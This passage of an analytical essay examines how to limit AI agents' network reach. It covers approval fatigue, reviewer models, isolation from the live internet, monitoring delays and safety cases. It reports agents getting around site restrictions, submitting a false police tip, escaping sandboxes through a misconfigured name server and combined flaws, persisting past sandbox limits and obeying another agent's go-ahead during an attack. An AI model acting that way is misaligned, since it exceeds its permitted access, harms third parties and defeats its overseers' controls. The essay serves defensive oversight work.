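The number of entries in a list of permitted hosts is a poor measure of network reach, because one entry can cover much more than another. Rewarding low counts would make the measure worse, because an engineer could replace 40 exact entries with one wildcard, which would reduce the count to one but could let the agent contact more hosts than before.

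The Rule of Two avoids long counts but is coarse. Access to one person's calendar and access to a company's whole payroll both count as property B, so two agents can both satisfy the rule even though a failure of one would be far more serious than a failure of the other.

Numbers are still useful where the unit measures something that matters. A cap in gigabytes per day works for model weights because the file is large, its size is known, and a thief needs most of it. Hours work for limiting how long a connection stays open. Destinations and credentials are usually better described in words than counted.

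Setting a limit can also help a company learn what data leaves its systems. Anthropic calls its bandwidth controls a "forcing function" for understanding and governing how data leaves its internal systems, and says this improved its ability to detect and respond to threats. Even a poorly chosen limit might bring some of the same benefit, because engineers would still have to find out what data was leaving, but it would be a mistake to then cite that limit as a measure of safety.

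### Whether approvals become routine

Meta warns that a design can satisfy the Rule of Two and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning. This is likely if every refusal becomes a request to a person, because there would be so many requests. At the average of 10.5 refusals per run in *Permission Denied*, a developer who ran 20 such tasks a day would receive 210 requests. The developer would also be inclined to approve them in order to get the tasks finished.

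One remedy is to ask for human approval less often. The operator can decide on ordinary access before the task begins, refuse most other requests automatically, and ask a person only about large increases. For the largest, the operator could require a second person's agreement, as in the two-party authorization that Anthropic lists among its ASL-3 security measures. A second approval would be far too slow for installing a package, but it seems reasonable for giving a powerful model live internet access.

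Another remedy is to have a second model review the requests. Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which another model examines actions that need elevated permissions, then blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the Hugging Face incident. Claude Code's auto mode also uses a reviewing model, and Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* notes that this mode is now the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. A model therefore already makes the routine decisions for many users.

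Fatigue doesn't affect a model reviewer, but an agent can still get a dangerous request approved by asking repeatedly. If the reviewer wrongly approves 2% of dangerous requests and each decision is independent, an agent that makes ten such requests has about an 18% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). The record of refusals therefore matters as much as any single decision, because it can show that an agent keeps asking for access it should not have.

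Meta admits that the Rule of Two is a poor fit for background work, where asking a person for approval may be disruptive or ineffective. It plans to research whether oversight agents could supervise instead. Until that works, removing one of the three properties is safer for such tasks, even if it makes the agent less useful.

### What survives of the comparison with money

These objections don't rule out the four elements of a budget, because none of the elements requires a total. An operator can set limits in advance, allot access to a task, record its use and control increases without deciding how many units of reach a database counts as. The approver is the weakest of the four, because a person or model that approves almost everything provides little check.

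Network budgets differ from money budgets in other ways. An agent that hasn't used its access to a package registry should not get access to the payroll server in exchange, even though a department may be allowed to spend leftover travel money on chairs. Overspending can sometimes be repaid, but closing a connection does not recover a customer list that the agent has already sent out. The limit therefore has to prevent the harm, because a good log can't undo it.

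Unlike unused money, an unused connection is not worth keeping, because it only adds risk. If the log shows that an agent has not contacted a host for three months, the operator can remove the host from the list. If the agent later needs that host, a task will fail and somebody can ask for the host to be restored.

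## Cutting off live internet access, and whether isolation is enough

An operator could decide to allow no live internet access. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both did this for part of their research, two weeks apart.

### What Anthropic found before the cut-off

Anthropic ended live internet access in all its internal evaluations on 9 October. On the same day it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts Claude's unintended actions into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used outside web services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool.

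Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as significantly less severe than the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that one of the cases was an invented police tip. A false tip could waste an officer's day or direct suspicion at somebody, even though it doesn't damage a computer.

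These cases are probably a better guide to ordinary agents than the break-ins, which happened during hacking exercises. An agent that browses the web for an office worker will rarely be asked to attack anything, but it will come across forms and paywalls every day.

A narrower network policy might have prevented some of these actions. An agent that can only retrieve pages usually can't submit a form. That limit is much less effective at keeping the agent from data behind a fee, because reading the data is also a retrieval. To prevent all four kinds of action with rules about destinations and request types, someone would have had to anticipate each one, whereas removing the live connection prevents them all.

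Anthropic has found problems late, which is another reason to remove the connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search for break-ins missed one because it relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts so that it could disclose quickly. A company that has to search hundreds of millions of transcripts to learn what its agents did online is unlikely to catch a bad action in time to stop it.

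The cut-off also leaves a gap because it covers only evaluations. Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude took some of these actions during internal use rather than in tests. An employee's agent often needs real websites to do its work, so Anthropic would have to protect those websites in some other way.

### OpenAI's September incident

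On 20 September, a model inside OpenAI got onto the internet during a training run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, attributes this to a misconfigured name server, which handles domain name lookups. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, adds that the agent used this route to contact a remote chatbot, and mentions the case as one of several showing that agents were still getting out after the summer.

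The access was limited, but the route matters because a name server is easy to overlook when mapping an agent's reach. People tend to think of it as a directory, not a destination. The case is closer to Anthropic's open connection than to the Hugging Face incident because the model got out through a configuration mistake rather than an unknown flaw, though it still had to find the mistake.

OpenAI paused its most advanced training work for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October. On 23 October it announced that its most advanced models now train without the live internet and instead search and browse a stored copy of the web. The company cited the current state of alignment research, monitoring systems, and internet infrastructure security. It can work on the first two itself, but it can't fix every poorly protected website an agent might come across. The restriction will stay until better safeguards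 are in place.

OpenAI tested the new arrangement by having its strongest models attack it. The models found real flaws, but no easy way to escape without OpenAI's monitors noticing.

The agents no longer have live web access, but Constantin reports that the environment can't yet be fully isolated because tests need some outside connections to run and to let people monitor them. Those connections also need guarding, including the ones that exist for safety.

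The rule also applies only to research settings. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes these from customers' use of released models, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety and alignment training.

### What a stored web keeps and loses

A stored web keeps most of what an agent needs to practise research, since it can still search, follow links, compare sources and read documentation. Evaluators can also repeat a test months later with the same pages, whereas a live site may have changed. They can remove published answers from the store beforehand, which should reduce the kind of cheating that NIST found.

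Without live access, an agent mainly loses the ability to do anything that requires a response from a website. A stored copy of an airline's website can show last month's fares, but it can't sell a ticket or reject a badly completed form. Developers can build simulated websites that do respond, and OpenAI plans to use simulated versions of the internet alongside the stored pages. But a simulated site includes only the behaviour its builders thought of, so an agent trained only on simulated sites may be less prepared for real ones.

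An agent cut off from the live internet might also learn to treat every website as a simulation. That would be a problem if it later goes online. Claude Mythos 5, for example, repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation while it was attacking real systems.

Some pages will be missing from the store. Suppose a task needs k particular pages, and the store holds each one with probability q. If the pages are independent of each other,

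P(all k pages are there) = qᵏ

With q = 0.95 and k = 20, this is about 0.36, so nearly two thirds of such tasks would lack at least one page. Results on real tasks should be better, because a store that has one page on a topic probably has others, and an agent can often find the same fact elsewhere.

Missing pages could also affect safety. OpenAI's earlier trouble began with agents that could not finish their tasks. A stored web closes the easiest way out, but its missing pages may give agents more reason to look for another.

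OpenAI is trying to deal with this in training. It says its graders (the automatic checks that score an agent's attempt) increasingly assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. They reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If this works, an agent that finds a page missing would report it. An agent might also learn to call hard tasks broken to avoid the work, so grading them correctly requires knowing which tasks are actually broken.

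### What the pauses cost

The clearest drawback so far has been lost time. Before the 11-day pause in September, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The two pauses add up to 25 days in the roughly ten weeks between its disclosure of the Hugging Face incident and 1 October, although they may not have covered the same work. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while the company ran smaller ones to gather evidence about safety. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. OpenAI described the cost and the delays to its research as great, but gave no figure for the cost.

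Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that separating AI data centres from the internet would more or less mean moving research teams to the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He was unsure whether the safety benefit would justify the burden on a company that did this alone.

OpenAI has taken a less drastic step. It has removed live web access from agents in training but kept some outside links, so its researchers can presumably still work remotely. The worry about acting alone is also weaker now that two leading companies have restricted live access within the same month. Another developer could still save time by keeping its agents online, though it could lose that advantage if one of them attacked someone.

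### The argument for barriers that ignore motives

An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI complained in September that nearly every post they wrote on X drew five to ten comments about their failure to secure a sandbox or asking why the company couldn't just disconnect its models. The engineer thought these comments reflected a growing gap between most people's experience and what the leading labs are dealing with. A month later, OpenAI did something fairly close to what the commenters wanted.

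The argument for disconnecting an agent is that a barrier can work even if nobody knows the model's goals. If the agent's machine has no route to the internet, the agent cannot send a request there, whether it is obedient or hostile. This is especially valuable during training, because the training has not yet finished producing the alignment that a developer would otherwise rely on.

Barriers are also easier to check than a model's motives. An engineer can send a test request and find out at once whether a particular route is open. Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the test and acted differently.

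A supporter of isolation could add that many of the failures in 2026 happened in systems that were not actually isolated. Anthropic's test environments had an open connection that nobody knew about, and OpenAI's name server was misconfigured. Green also criticises OpenAI for rebuilding its package service in July without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Companies know how to avoid ordinary mistakes like these.

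This is a good reason to expect that better isolation will help, but not that it will be enough. Well-funded companies with strong security teams made these mistakes, and others will presumably make them again. OpenAI had also tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July. Its agents got past it by combining flaws the company didn't know about, which routine patching would not have fixed.

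### Why isolation may not hold

OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it has not yet discovered. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) endorses the view that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills.

Persistence makes the problem worse. In July 2026, OpenAI compared a new model with its predecessors, which would stop and return to the user when they hit a limit of the sandbox. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. An operator who used the same sandbox for both could have thought the barrier was strong because the older models stopped when they reached it.

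Cutting off live internet access reduces G, the network reach an operator gives an agent. But R(M, G), the reach that model M could obtain starting from G, may still grow with each new model, so the operator has some reason to care whether the model will try to extend its reach.

People who emphasise alignment and monitoring also point out that an isolated agent can't do many of the jobs people want agents for. Anthropic divides deployment risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says that safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage only grows as agents gain abilities and access. Even so, Anthropic thinks the balance increasingly favours using agents, if it can make the products safe, because people also lose more and more by going without them.

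In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green argues from the example of OpenAI's message board that personal agents belonging to different people could influence each other in the same way through email, Slack or shared documents. Green concludes that such agents have the ingredients of a worm, an attack that spreads by itself from one system to the next, but has not seen one of this kind outside research. Green says that the post is mostly an assessment of arguments made by others.

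A company can remove email access while an agent is in training, but an agent whose job is to answer email needs that access. Separate sandboxes would then provide little protection against a harmful message that arrives by email.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it appears. A training run rarely needs to change anything in the outside world, so a developer can cut off live access and lose mainly realism and convenience. A deployed agent often has to act on real systems, so its operator has to rely more on how it behaves. Both settings still need isolation and well-behaved agents, because research environments keep some outside links and deployed agents have many connections they don't need.

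### How much the hundredfold result supports

OpenAI found a hundredfold drop in compromises with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt (the product's standing instructions), the most striking result in favour of relying on behaviour. If that held generally, few network controls could compete on cost, because the change requires no new training or hardware.

There is reason to be careful with this figure because it comes from OpenAI's own test on a single benchmark. The wording, that the tendency "can drop over 100x", also leaves open how large a typical drop would be. The comparison changes the harness and the prompt together, so an operator who copied only the prompt might get much less of the benefit.

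A ratio is also hard to use without the rates behind it. A hundredfold reduction could be a fall from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. Across 10,000 runs, the first would leave about 50 compromises and the second about one.

The protection is also not always available where the danger is greatest, because tests of a model's full abilities, like OpenAI's in July, leave it out on purpose. Restoring the full production set-up might make such a test much safer but also much less informative about those abilities.

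Instructions can also become less effective when an agent receives messages from other agents. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The first agent did not have the production system prompt, so the incident is not a counterexample to OpenAI's result, but it does suggest that testing agents individually could overstate how well instructions work in a group.

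Anthropic's two-part description of risk helps to show what a hundredfold drop is worth. If p is the chance of a serious failure and D is the damage it would do, then

expected damage = p × D

Suppose better instructions reduce p, the probability of a failure, a hundredfold. The operator is reassured and connects the agent to systems where a failure would do 1,000 times as much damage. The expected damage is now ten times what it was at the start, because the added reach outweighs the real improvement in behaviour.

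### How fast monitoring would have to work

OpenAI's monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The company later concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI reached that conclusion already knowing which behaviour to look for. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and when staff received a warning about the same test in June, they decided to let it continue.

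The new rules try to fix that by changing what happens when people are unsure. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, responders must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test could continue unless staff had a reason to stop it.

An activity could therefore run for up to an hour after detection. A shutdown within an hour would have been quick enough to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, which took hours to spread. It would be too slow to stop an agent from sending a false police tip or a stolen password, which can take less than a second. To prevent harms like these, the operator has to block the action beforehand, either by withholding the connection or by checking each request. In the long term, OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully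 autonomous for severe problems, which would shorten the delay, but the shutdown would still come after the first bad action.

### Reach in operating rules and safety cases

OpenAI already includes reach in its rules for running agents. It relies on monitoring, alignment and security measures, and adapts all three to the model's capabilities, its operating environment and the level of risk. It defines security measures as those that "limit what AI systems can access or affect", which is very close to the definition of network reach.

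One of its rules is also precise enough to check. For higher-risk work, taking over a single workload or supporting service must not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. In the terms of k-zero day safety, k must be at least 2. This is a sensible minimum, but it may leave too little margin, because the agents in July combined several flaws.

OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The decision to restart should also cover network reach, since the agents were back on the internet within two days of the restart in July.

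These rules could eventually become part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

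Network reach is one of the easier subjects for such a document. For a training run, the central claim might be that agents can read only stored pages and that no single flaw would give them access to the live internet. An engineer could support the claim about stored pages with a network analysis and test requests, and the claim about flaws with the results of attacks by the strongest available model. The document would also list the network connections that remain for running and monitoring the test, and the events that would make it outdated, such as a stronger model, a new shared service or any unexplained contact.

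The claim about flaws would still be much weaker than its equivalent in aviation. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft part will fail from long records of similar parts in similar conditions. A sandbox has to withstand a different attacker each time the company trains a new model, so a good record with last year's models is only modest evidence about this year's.

Restricting which places an agent can contact also doesn't restrict what it may do there. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) treats these as separate problems, with sandboxing for the first and limits on the agent's authority for the second. In its example, a gym's booking agent was restricted in which service it could call, but not in whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a particular person, resource and condition, and ensuring that authority can only narrow when one agent delegates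 work to another. The police tip is similar, because an agent might have a good reason to visit a police website but none to report a crime there.

Companies' rules for running and overseeing agents should cover network reach, since it is one of the few conditions companies can set and check before the model does anything. No live internet access is a reasonable default for training and most testing, and anyone who wants an exception should have to justify it. Deployed agents need rules that specify their connections, the actions allowed at each one, who monitors the agent, and who can stop it.

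The rules should also state, while the runs are still offline, what evidence would justify restoring access. OpenAI intends to keep them offline until safeguards improve, but people can disagree about when that has happened, and a company that has just lost 25 days of training has an incentive to decide early.
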